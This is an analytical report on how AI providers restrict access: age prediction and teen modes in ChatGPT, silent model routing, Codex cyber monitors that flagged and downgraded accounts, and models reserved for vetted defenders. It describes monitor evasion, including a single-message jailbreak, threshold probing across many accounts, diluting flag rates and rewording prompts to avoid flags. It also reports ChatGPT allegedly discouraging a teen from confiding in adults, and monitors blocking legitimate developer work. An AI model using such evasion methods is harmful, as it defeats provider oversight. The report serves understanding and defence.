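To limit where requests come from, a provider can block requests from whole countries, as Anthropic does with China, or a customer can restrict a key to the network addresses of its own servers. Restricting a key this way is easy for a company whose servers never move, and it would make a key found on a public website useless to most thieves. It is much less convenient for people who work from home or travel.

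Country limits have a weak record. Anthropic's resellers and the routing services that OpenAI described let customers in excluded places send requests through other countries, and the Russian student appears to have done the same through a bot hosted abroad. The limits also create customers for resellers, including people with harmless projects and no legal way to pay. The closest measurement comes from LinkedIn, where a rule that flagged access from a new country would have missed nearly all the confirmed stolen accounts.

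Companies that share indicators can detect an operation that looks small to each of them. In some of the February cases, Anthropic's industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which strengthened the attribution. Sharing also makes it easier to detect a reseller that spreads its customers across several AI services. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many accounts this sharing has helped stop.

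The main danger of shared lists for honest users is that one company's mistake spreads to the others. A customer wrongly listed by one AI company might lose access to several, without knowing which one to ask for a correction. As with email blocklists, a listing can also affect bystanders, because a listed IP address may belong to a university or a mobile network, and a listed payment card may belong to the victim of a theft. Companies can limit the damage by attaching the evidence and an expiry date to each indicator, and by doing their own investigation before they restrict anyone.

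## Routing by a user's inferred age or distress, 2025 to 2026

Most of the scores described so far protect other people from the sender, but in September 2025 OpenAI began to build routes to protect the sender. It announced a plan to estimate which ChatGPT users were under 18 and started moving emotional conversations to a different model. A month earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company. According to 404 Media, they allege that ChatGPT urged him not to talk to adults about what he was going through.

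### How ChatGPT estimates age

ChatGPT asks new users their age, but a child can give a false one. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) proposed estimating age from other evidence and treating users as minors when their age was uncertain. The company said it put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these principles conflicted.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT on 20 January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the user's stated age, the age of the account, the usual hours of activity and patterns of use over time. A help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. Neither page gives the weights or the cut-off. The estimate can change, so an adult's account may be reclassified after months on the ordinary version.

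Users predicted to be under 18 keep their accounts, but ChatGPT shows them less graphic violence, sexual or violent role-play, and content that promotes extreme dieting or dangerous challenges. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI expanded these protections into ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes homework help that guides students through a problem, reminders to take breaks, and a rule that the chatbot should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, gets this version automatically. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to complete the global rollout within two weeks, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) gives 8 September as the expected date for Australia. In January,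 OpenAI had promised to bring age prediction to the European Union "in the coming weeks", and Notebookcheck found the same promise still on the help page in August.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter limits to subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods when it has information that a user is, or probably is, a minor. With these users, the model should not present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and it should encourage teenagers who seem to need help to talk to a parent, teacher or other trusted person. The method resembles the second refusal boundary for accounts with a higher cyber risk. In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases, Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. The teen protections were already on in these tests, so the results do not show how often ChatGPT recognises a minor.

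### Missed minors

In *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, Keegan cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's age-prediction system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI was then planning a mode that would produce erotic content for adults, and staff worried that misclassified minors would gain access to it. The company delayed the mode, saying it wanted to focus on other products.

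The system did worse in an outside test. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, included accounts that testers had registered as belonging to 19-year-olds. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts in a week, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT replied with a remark about what people are like at 13 but never moved the accounts to the teen version.

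Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the group's testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. The test does have a weakness, because patterns of use take time to build up and the testers were presumably adults who worked adult hours, so some of the signals may have correctly pointed to an adult. But a real 13-year-old who lies at sign-up also starts with a new account and a false age. A single mention of being 13 could come from a novelist or from a parent asking on a child's behalf, but repeated statements together with a week of schoolwork are harder to explain that way.

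Identifying minors is useful only if the teen version is safer for them. Common Sense Media ran the same prompts on teen accounts before and after the August launch. Among replies that its clinical reviewers thought should offer crisis help, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% before the launch and 23% after. The share of replies that recommended a particular kind of doctor or therapist fell from 68% to 58%. But the new version suggested talking to a trusted adult more often, and it refused explicit sexual role-play. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the declines.

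### The cost of each mistake

A minor mistaken for an adult may get sexual role-play or encouragement to diet dangerously, while an adult mistaken for a minor loses access to some material and may resent being treated as a child. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this happened to some paying adult subscribers.

The rule for setting a threshold works here too. Let q be the chance that a user is a minor, A the cost of treating an adult as a minor, and M the cost of treating a minor as an adult. The teen version is the better choice when

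q > A / (A + M)

If treating a minor as an adult is 19 times as bad as treating an adult as a minor, an account should get the teen version when the chance that it belongs to a minor is above 5%. Of 100 accounts that each have a 6% chance, all would get the teen version, although about 94 would belong to adults. OpenAI's default to the teen version when unsure makes sense if it weighs the errors roughly this way.

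A simple way to correct mistakes lowers A, the burden on a misjudged adult. If it cut A by four-fifths, the threshold would fall to about 1%, and the provider could reasonably misjudge many more adults. Each of them would have to choose between the teen version and proving their age. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to Common Sense Media. If 900 million of them were adults, misjudging 1% would force 9 million people to make that choice.

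Age is easier to check than intent because a document can prove it. Every adult who corrects the age-prediction system after it classifies them as a minor gives OpenAI a reliable label for improving the system. Minors classified as adults have little reason to report the error, so these labels mostly cover adults mistaken for minors. Teen accounts linked to a parent's account could help supply the missing labels, but those teenagers have not hidden their age and may behave differently from those who have.

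### Proving age with a face or a document

If ChatGPT moves an adult to the teen version, they receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an identity-checking company, then asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and stops predicting the user's age.

Some users objected as soon as the rollout began. TechRadar quotes one who would rather cancel a subscription than send a selfie, and reports a wider fear that OpenAI was preparing to identify everyone. The best evidence that documents submitted for age checks can leak comes from Discord, a chat platform, which announced in October 2025 that attackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Discord blamed 5CA, a customer service contractor,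 which denied that anyone had breached its systems. The contractor had used the IDs to review appeals about age, so the people at risk were often trying to correct a decision, as a misjudged ChatGPT user would be.

In February 2026, Discord announced that it would put all accounts on teen settings by default. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, responded with *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026), which argues that mandatory age checks lead to censorship and surveillance. Discord answered that it could estimate most users' ages from information it already had, and that most of the others could use a video selfie that never left their device.

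Persona came under scrutiny that month. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, reported that researchers had found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files openly accessible online. The files showed that Persona could run 269 kinds of checks, including comparing faces with watchlists, and could give people risk scores. Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, replied that the files were website code already present on every user's device, and that clients choose only the checks they need. By then, Discord had ended a short trial of Persona's service.

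OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or ID and that Persona deletes them within seven days. It does receive a date of birth or an age estimate. Users can cover the number on their ID, and those who prefer not to verify can continue with the teen version. Quick deletion limits how much a thief could steal at once, but users have to trust Persona to do it. An adult whose work involves violent or sexual material, such as a crime novelist, is also less free to choose the teen version.

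### Sensitive conversations and the unannounced switch

In late September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that routed messages one at a time, unlike age prediction, which applies to a whole account. When a conversation became sensitive or emotional, ChatGPT could override the user's choice of GPT-4o and send the message to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

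OpenAI mentioned a routing system for people in "acute distress" in a blog post on 2 September, but ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models. On 27 September, a user who writes as Lex published evidence of the switching. Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* traced messages to an undocumented model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". According to The Decoder, Lex found that harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona often triggered the switch.

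Paying users complained that OpenAI was secretly overriding their choice of model. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, noted that they could not turn the feature off and compared their experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September that the switch was temporary, applied to single messages and was meant to give sensitive subjects extra care (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He added that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked," which helps only users who already suspect a switch. OpenAI also gave itself 120 days to improve the system, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*.

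A user switched by mistake loses one answer from the model they chose, which is much less harmful than spending months in the wrong age group. Secrecy made the mistake seem worse. A company fighting fraud has some reason to hide what triggers its checks, since attackers would learn to avoid them. That reason is weaker when the checks look for distress, although some of GPT-4o's admirers would no doubt have tried to avoid the switch.

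### Safety notes carried between conversations

Checking messages one at a time can miss a danger that is only apparent across several conversations. Suppose a user writes on Monday that they want to die, then opens a new conversation on Thursday to ask for help with a farewell letter to friends. Read on its own, the request for a letter could come from someone moving abroad.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries to connect sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short, factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, covering suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT consults them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time and does not use them for general memory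 or personalisation.

OpenAI tested this work on conversations it had designed to be difficult. The table shows how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response after the updates, which also included new training.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The company did not publish the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of unsafe replies. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A factual error can affect later conversations until the summary expires. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

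Common Sense Media's test of a separate ChatGPT feature, alerts to parents, suggests how a system that relies on a user's history can fail. Testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account and described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. In wider testing, the group received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of such conversations, and concluded that the alerts depend on accumulated history. OpenAI told the group that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent links an account, which may explain some of the failures, but other test accounts had been linked for longer. If the group is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months only for homework could disclose a crisis without triggering an alert.

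OpenAI has said that it may explore similar methods for biology or cyber safety. Notes might help less there because an attacker, unlike most people in distress, has a reason to switch accounts and leave the notes behind. The notes would also need to record who authorised the work. If a note mentioned a request for an exploit but not that a client had ordered the security test, ChatGPT might refuse the tester's next request.

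## Flagged accounts switched to a weaker model, February and March 2026

In 2025, ChatGPT switched individual messages in emotional conversations to another model. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI introduced a broader switch in Codex, its coding agent. If an account's activity looked like work on a cyberattack, OpenAI sent the account's traffic to a weaker model. The owner could get the stronger model back by proving their identity.

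The stronger model was GPT-5.3-Codex, released that day. It was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous abilities. A High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. The tests used prepared puzzles, web applications and simulated networks without active defenders, so passing them did not prove that the model could attack a real, well-defended target, but OpenAI applied the rating because it could not rule this out.

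Defenders wanted the same abilities as attackers. In December 2025, OpenAI described how a researcher used Codex to study React2Shell, a known flaw. He set up a local copy of the software, looked for points of attack and fed it malformed input, and came across other suspicious behaviour along the way. An intruder might take the same steps. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Codex model, adds trusted access program for cyber defense* reported that verified security experts would get a less restricted version of GPT-5.2-Codex, the model released that month.

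With the February launch, this became a pilot programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

At first, every logged-in user could use the model's full cyber abilities. Those who often used them for high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep access. The programme covered work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and taking malware apart to see how it works. Verified users who kept asking for harmful help could still lose access.

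### From a flagged message to a flagged account

OpenAI sorted cyber requests into three categories and trained the model to treat each differently.

| Category | What it covers | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Educational or routine security work that could also help an attacker | Full help |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploits, large-scale scanning, searches for flaws by an AI agent | As much help as possible without the risky details |
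| Harmful action | Working malware, or theft of passwords or data from other people's systems | Refusal, or a safer alternative |

The middle category includes much of what professional testers do all day, and a monitor cannot easily separate it from the first.

The monitor had the same two stages as the later one for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI set the fast classifier to pick out at least 90% of messages about cybersecurity, and the reasoning model then sorted the user's prompts and the agent's tool use and answers into these categories. OpenAI used the results to switch some traffic to a weaker model, record each account's behaviour, and find cases for its investigators.

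OpenAI tested the second stage on difficult examples that security experts had labelled by hand. It caught 77.8% of the risky prompts and 88.8% of the risky answers, but only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. The examples included borderline cases and tricks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor. Most real messages are easier to judge, but risky messages are also much rarer in real traffic, which makes a larger share of the flags wrong. The company said it had chosen to catch more dangerous messages even though this meant blocking some harmless ones.

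Flags then counted towards an account's record. OpenAI used a system of strikes and could escalate accounts to expert review. A flagged session went through further automated analysis and, in some high-risk cases, a person read it. The reviewer considered how much harm the account could do and what its owner seemed to intend. OpenAI could then issue a warning, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber abilities, or suspend or ban the account. It did not publish the thresholds, which differed between products.

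Counting strikes penalizes heavy users. If a developer sends 2,000 messages a week and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them, the developer gets 10 flags. An attacker who sends 10 harmful requests gets about eight at the monitor's measured rate, so any limit low enough to stop the attacker would also stop the developer. The provider could instead look at the share of messages flagged, but the attacker could lower that share to 0.5% by adding harmless messages until the total reached about 1,600. An AI agent can easily send that many.

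### The wrongful switches of February

On 12 February, a subscriber to the expensive Pro plan noticed that Codex had become much slower during the afternoon and that its answers felt different. The subscriber turned on Codex's logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering, although they had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex. Their post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), links to an earlier complaint on Codex's public issue tracker. The subscriber later added that the switching had come back even though they had verified their identity, which was the official remedy.

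Codex gave no warning at that point. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes OpenAI's plan to add notices to every version of Codex, with a link to the identity check. The code for the notice arrived on 16 February, eleven days after the launch. In *add(core): safety check downgrade warning*, Matin (2026) describes how Codex compares the model the user asked for with the one the server reports and, if they differ, shows a warning that explains the switch and points to Trusted Access. Before that, users who didn't read the logs had to guess from the speed and quality of the answers whether they had been switched.

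It is unclear how many people OpenAI switched by mistake. OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but this was a forecast about traffic, and the complaints were about accounts. The surviving reports come from developers, some on paid plans, who said their work was unrelated to attacks.

The cause is only partly clear. Some users wrote at the time that a bug had wrongly flagged accounts and that OpenAI had fixed it. OpenAI's pages acknowledged that the monitors could flag harmless work while the company was still adjusting them. The cause matters for judging the method because if a monitor often misclassifies ordinary work as an attack, false flags will continue even after a bug is fixed.

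Users continued to report wrongful flags after February, so a bug that month cannot explain all of them. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an article on a developer's blog, collects several complaints from the issue tracker. In April, one user reported a flag while reorganising a program's interface, and another while preparing an entry for a machine learning competition. An OpenAI collaborator thanked one of them and said the report would help tune the classifier.

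The lack of notice also led some users to suspect bad faith. In the same forum thread, one accused OpenAI of using false triggers to take the model away from people until they handed over an ID. There is no evidence that this was the aim, but many affected users first learned that they had been getting a weaker model without being told, and then that they needed to pass an identity check to get the stronger one back.

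### The March reversal

On 5 March, four weeks after the launch, OpenAI stopped switching flagged accounts to a weaker model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) states, "We no longer downgrade the model for cyber use cases". The company instead blocked individual messages and took measures against accounts and individual users. Which of these applied to a customer depended largely on whether OpenAI stored that customer's data.

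Where OpenAI could review messages later, it could let a doubtful request through, monitor use, and act against malicious users afterwards. For customers with zero data retention, nobody could reread the messages, so OpenAI ran classifiers while the model was answering and blocked high-risk content. The check did not delay the answer, so the customer might see the beginning of a reply before the block took effect.

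In both cases, enough flags could lead to deeper automated analysis of the account. OpenAI limited human review to customers whose data it kept.

Zero-retention customers who had joined Trusted Access did not get these message-level blocks. OpenAI thus relied on an identity check in place of the history it had agreed not to keep. This is a lenient substitute, because an identity document does not show what a sender has asked for in the past month.

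The two arrangements lead to different errors. A hospital with zero retention might not get a harmless answer about its own network, while a small software firm without it would get the answer and perhaps be reviewed later. But an attacker who does not ask for zero retention could also get a useful answer before anyone acts.

The system card gives no reason for dropping the switch. The complaints probably played a part, but OpenAI had already announced in its GPT-5.3-Codex documentation that it would move from account-level to request-level checks "in most cases", because Trusted Access might not suit everyone. GPT-5.4 Thinking was also the first general-purpose model with these cyber safeguards, so switching whole accounts would have affected people who used it for letters and spreadsheets as well as code.

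OpenAI acknowledged the weakness of account-level measures from the start, calling account enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool" in both system cards and predicting that the monitor would flag valuable, legitimate work. Since March, it has mostly tried to restrict what flagged accounts can do in risky fields and leave the rest of their work alone. But it has continued to judge accounts. By June it was again running extra checks on every request from some flagged accounts, and in September it gave GPT-6 Astra a stricter refusal boundary for risky accounts.

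### What each kind of check can detect

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines AI models, shows that a message-level check can miss forbidden requests. The institute tested GPT-5.3-Codex with the monitor switched on and blocking. In about ten hours, its testers wrote a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the safeguards, that fitted into a single message. They got answers to 78% of the forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each.

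A check that evaluates each message separately treats the two-hundredth attempt the same as the first. An account-level check would detect repeated blocked attempts at the same thing and could close the account well before the two-hundredth. But once an attacker finds a wording that works, they can use it from a new account with a clean record.

OpenAI's outside testers also got past its safeguards. One group spent 1,375 hours looking for jailbreaks that would work on all six forbidden requests in a set, and found six such jailbreaks. Another spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful content that the monitor failed to flag, and experts confirmed 132 cases. OpenAI decided that neither result should stop the launch because the monitor was only one of several safeguards, and said it would fix the gaps. The more skilled groups found complete jailbreaks faster, which suggests that these hours are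 a poor guide to how long an expert attacker would need.

| | Message-level block | Account-level switch |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One request and its answer | Flags collected over days or weeks |
| Good at finding | A request for working malware from an account opened today | Two hundred versions of one refused request |
| Likely to miss | A harmful project split into ordinary-looking steps | An account's first harmful request, or work spread over several accounts |
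| Cost of a false positive | One lost answer | Worse answers to everything |

The last row describes the main problem in February. The developer with 2,000 messages a week and 10 false flags would lose 10 answers under a message-level block. Under an account-level switch, the developer would lose the equivalent of 400 answers if the weaker model is worth 80% as much as the stronger one. The message-level block is also milder for an attacker, who keeps the stronger model for every step that the monitor doesn't flag.

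### Complaints after the reversal

Developers continued to report false positives through the spring and summer. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, from the same blog as the April list, counts at least ten substantial complaints on the issue tracker between April and July 2026. They include complaints about flags on a government contractor's development work in May and on a defender's work on their own code on 11 July. One user said that false flags had also blocked the Trusted Access check, which was the way to get the restrictions lifted.

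These complaints are users' own reports, and OpenAI has not confirmed most of them. The dates are also somewhat approximate. Complaint 12171, for example, must date from around February, because the tracker numbers its entries in order and number 12125 is from that month. Ten complaints can't show how often accounts are wrongly flagged, because most people affected never file a report, and an attacker could file one as easily as a developer.

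OpenAI did confirm one fault in July, in a different safeguard called Guardian, which automatically reviews the actions Codex is about to take on a user's computer. On 9 July, a new version of Codex changed Guardian's instructions. Four days later, OpenAI restored the old ones and described the change in its release notes as "a prompting regression", meaning that the new wording had made the reviewer worse. According to the blog, Guardian had been treating routine uploads of code to a user's own private store as data theft. The release notes do not mention those uploads.

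The blog also states that Codex was still sending high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2 in July. That conflicts with the March system card and is hard to reconcile with a thread on OpenAI's forum about the removal of both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers. By 2 June, KenkoGeek (2026) was asking in that thread for GPT-5.3-Codex to be restored. The blog's claim seems to be based on documentation written for the February launch.

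In October, users' complaints shifted to bans. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* summarises a 404 Media report on people who used AI agents to reverse-engineer the software on their own devices. Some Codex users received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse", including one who had been examining Samsung televisions. On 26 October, two weeks after the first reports of bans, an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reported refusals but no bans.

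Some of the people affected check what household devices send back to their manufacturers, and they have begun moving to open models on their own computers, where neither company can monitor their use. A provider that wrongly flags a sender can therefore lose both the sender's business and the ability to monitor their requests.

The blog advises developers to state in the project's files that all security work is defensive, to ask for "weaknesses so we can fix them" instead of "vulnerabilities", and to replace words such as "exfiltration" with milder ones. It reports no test of whether this works. If the advice does work, attackers can read it and use it too. Its success would also mean that the monitor depends heavily on vocabulary, although OpenAI describes the second stage as a model that reasons about what a message would enable.

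### Safety identifiers and the rules in November 2026

OpenAI planned to accept safety identifiers in the API version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so that a customer's other users could keep their access despite one person's conduct.

The identifier also keeps different users' false alarms from being counted together. If a company has 10,000 users and each sets off one false alarm a year, together they produce about 190 a week. Without identifiers, that looks like a single sender with a worrying record. Identifiers let OpenAI see that hardly anyone has more than one flag, and that a user with 30 is unusual.

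A dishonest company could defeat this by inventing a new identifier for every request, but OpenAI can still restrict the whole organisation.

By November 2026, OpenAI applied the following rules to API models with a High or Critical cyber rating:

- If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model. Requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy".
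- If the customer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI may revoke access for the one user concerned, after warnings and a human review. If it sends none, the whole organisation may lose access.
- Customers with zero data retention face the same thresholds. OpenAI may also reject their individual requests, sometimes when part of the answer has already arrived.
- The restriction lasts seven days. A customer who needs access sooner can contact support.

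Identifiers mostly benefit companies with many users, because seven days without the model would be a crisis for a company whose product depends on it but only an inconvenience for a hobbyist. Adding identifiers takes these companies some work and lets OpenAI follow each person's behaviour over time, even if the identifier does not reveal a name.

The rules for Codex are separate. Someone who receives a "cyber abuse" warning on a ChatGPT subscription can appeal through a link in the email or a form. In the forum thread *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a user disputes such a warning. According to the reply, a web page editor the user had built may have set off an automatic check, and reviewers will look at the case but may not be able to say what the system detected. A developer who sends 2,000 messages a week would then have to appeal without knowing which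 message led to the warning.

### Telling users which model answered

The February users could at least find out that OpenAI had switched them, because the server's response named the model. In *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, Schmalbach (2026) argues that AI services should always provide a fuller record, which he calls a route receipt. It would list the model the user asked for, the model that answered, whether the service had fallen back on a substitute, which tools it had used, and whether a safety measure had affected the result.

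His main argument is that a product's name no longer identifies what produced an answer. He imagines a legal software company whose AI summary leaves out an important exception in a contract. The cause might be a new version of the model, a weaker substitute, a failed search or a cut-off document, and without a record the engineers can only guess. With a record, they can see that no substitute was involved and that the model was newer than the version they had tested. The developers in February had no such record, so someone whose code suddenly got worse could have spent the afternoon looking for a fault in their own instructions.

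Schmalbach compared the public documentation of eight AI platforms and serving systems in April 2026. Most already recorded some of these facts, such as the class of service a request received, but none supplied a complete receipt for each answer. The paper is a proposal, and he did not measure how often services switch models or whether receipts help users.

A receipt should also give the reason for a switch, because a user who sees only a different model's name may suspect the company of saving money. In the forum thread *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?*, one subscriber believed that OpenAI was mixing in an older model than the one they had selected. Nobody confirmed this, and the subscriber could not check. The day after Codex got its warning, its programmers added a general notice for any change of model. At first the notice could give only one reason, high-risk cyber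 activity, but according to *codex-protocol* (2026), the programmers left room for later uses such as managing capacity.

The argument for secrecy is that attackers learn from every notice. Suppose a provider switches an account after eight flags in a week and immediately tells the user. An attacker can sacrifice one account to find the limit, then stop at seven flags on each of the others. With 50 accounts, that allows 350 flagged requests a week without triggering a switch. If the switch were silent, the attacker might use the weaker model for days before noticing. Schmalbach accepts this concern and would keep thresholds, scores and filter details hidden from users.

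Not telling users about a switch offers less protection when they can detect it in other ways. In February, the response named the model and the change in speed was obvious, so an attentive attacker would have known within minutes. The lack of notice mostly hid the switch from honest users, who had no reason to check. To fool a careful attacker, OpenAI would have had to report the wrong model name, which would also have deceived every wrongly flagged customer about what they were paying for.

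Schmalbach proposes showing different people different amounts of detail. A user would see that a safety restriction applied. A developer would also see which model answered and a broad reason, and an auditor would see the full record under controlled conditions. The service would note on the receipt wherever it had withheld something. The warning added to Codex on 16 February is close to the developer's version, since it identifies the substitute model and the kind of risk without revealing the limit.

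A wrongly flagged developer still cannot see which message counted against them. Telling them would help them appeal, but it would also help an attacker rewrite the message. An auditor with the full records could examine a sample of flagged accounts and publish how many were false positives, which would reveal very little that attackers could use. It would also give developers a figure for how often accounts are wrongly flagged, which they did not have in February.

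## Models reserved for chosen organisations, April to August 2026

Any customer could use GPT-5.3-Codex until their account looked suspicious. In April 2026, Anthropic instead withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing.

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws worried Anthropic. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives three examples. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. It also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's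 access into complete control of a machine. Developers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for this work. The company said it would not release models of this class to everyone until it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers.

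### Choosing by reach

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the main criterion is that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the group included government bodies and that Anthropic would not name the new partners.

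This criterion measures what an organisation protects, unlike a reputation score, which is based on past behaviour. The threshold rule shows why a provider might consider both. In the earlier example of an unattended attack on a hardened system, even the verified security firm, at 0.1%, failed the 0.01% threshold. If the firm maintains software for so many people that its legitimate use is worth 100 times as much, the threshold rises to about 1% and the firm passes, although the provider has learned nothing new about its honesty.

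Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The announcement doesn't list these requirements, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are. At first, partners had to keep their findings within the programme. According to Tolomia, Anthropic later let partners share them with regulators, industry groups, software maintainers and the public, as long as they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws responsibly.

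### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of these flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

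Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The table tracks the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

About 9% of the flaws that people checked were false alarms, and more than a third were either false alarms or less serious than the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, some of them unchecked because the maintainers had asked for them directly. Finding flaws had become easy compared with fixing them. The maintainers had fixed 75 of those reported, a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow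 down.

### OpenAI's models for verified defenders

A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. The model could help examine compiled software for flaws without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot in February, would grow to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Only the programme's highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, starting with vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI warned that it might limit the model for customers with zero data retention and for those who reached it through another company's platform, because OpenAI could see less of who was using the model and why.

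GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access using a known flaw in React, a tool for building websites. When asked for a demonstration exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or offered safer help, such as a way to check for affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on, but declined to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to run the exploit against a live website and tested it on the practice server. The example doesn't show the user proving they have permission to attack the website, so protection against misuse has to come from OpenAI's vetting and monitoring of the account.

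OpenAI's reserved models were more permissive than its public ones, while Anthropic's was more capable. OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to outperform GPT-5.5 on every security test. Someone who stole access to it would therefore mostly get fewer refusals, which they might also get by jailbreaking the public model. Someone who stole access to Mythos Preview would get capabilities that no public model had in April.

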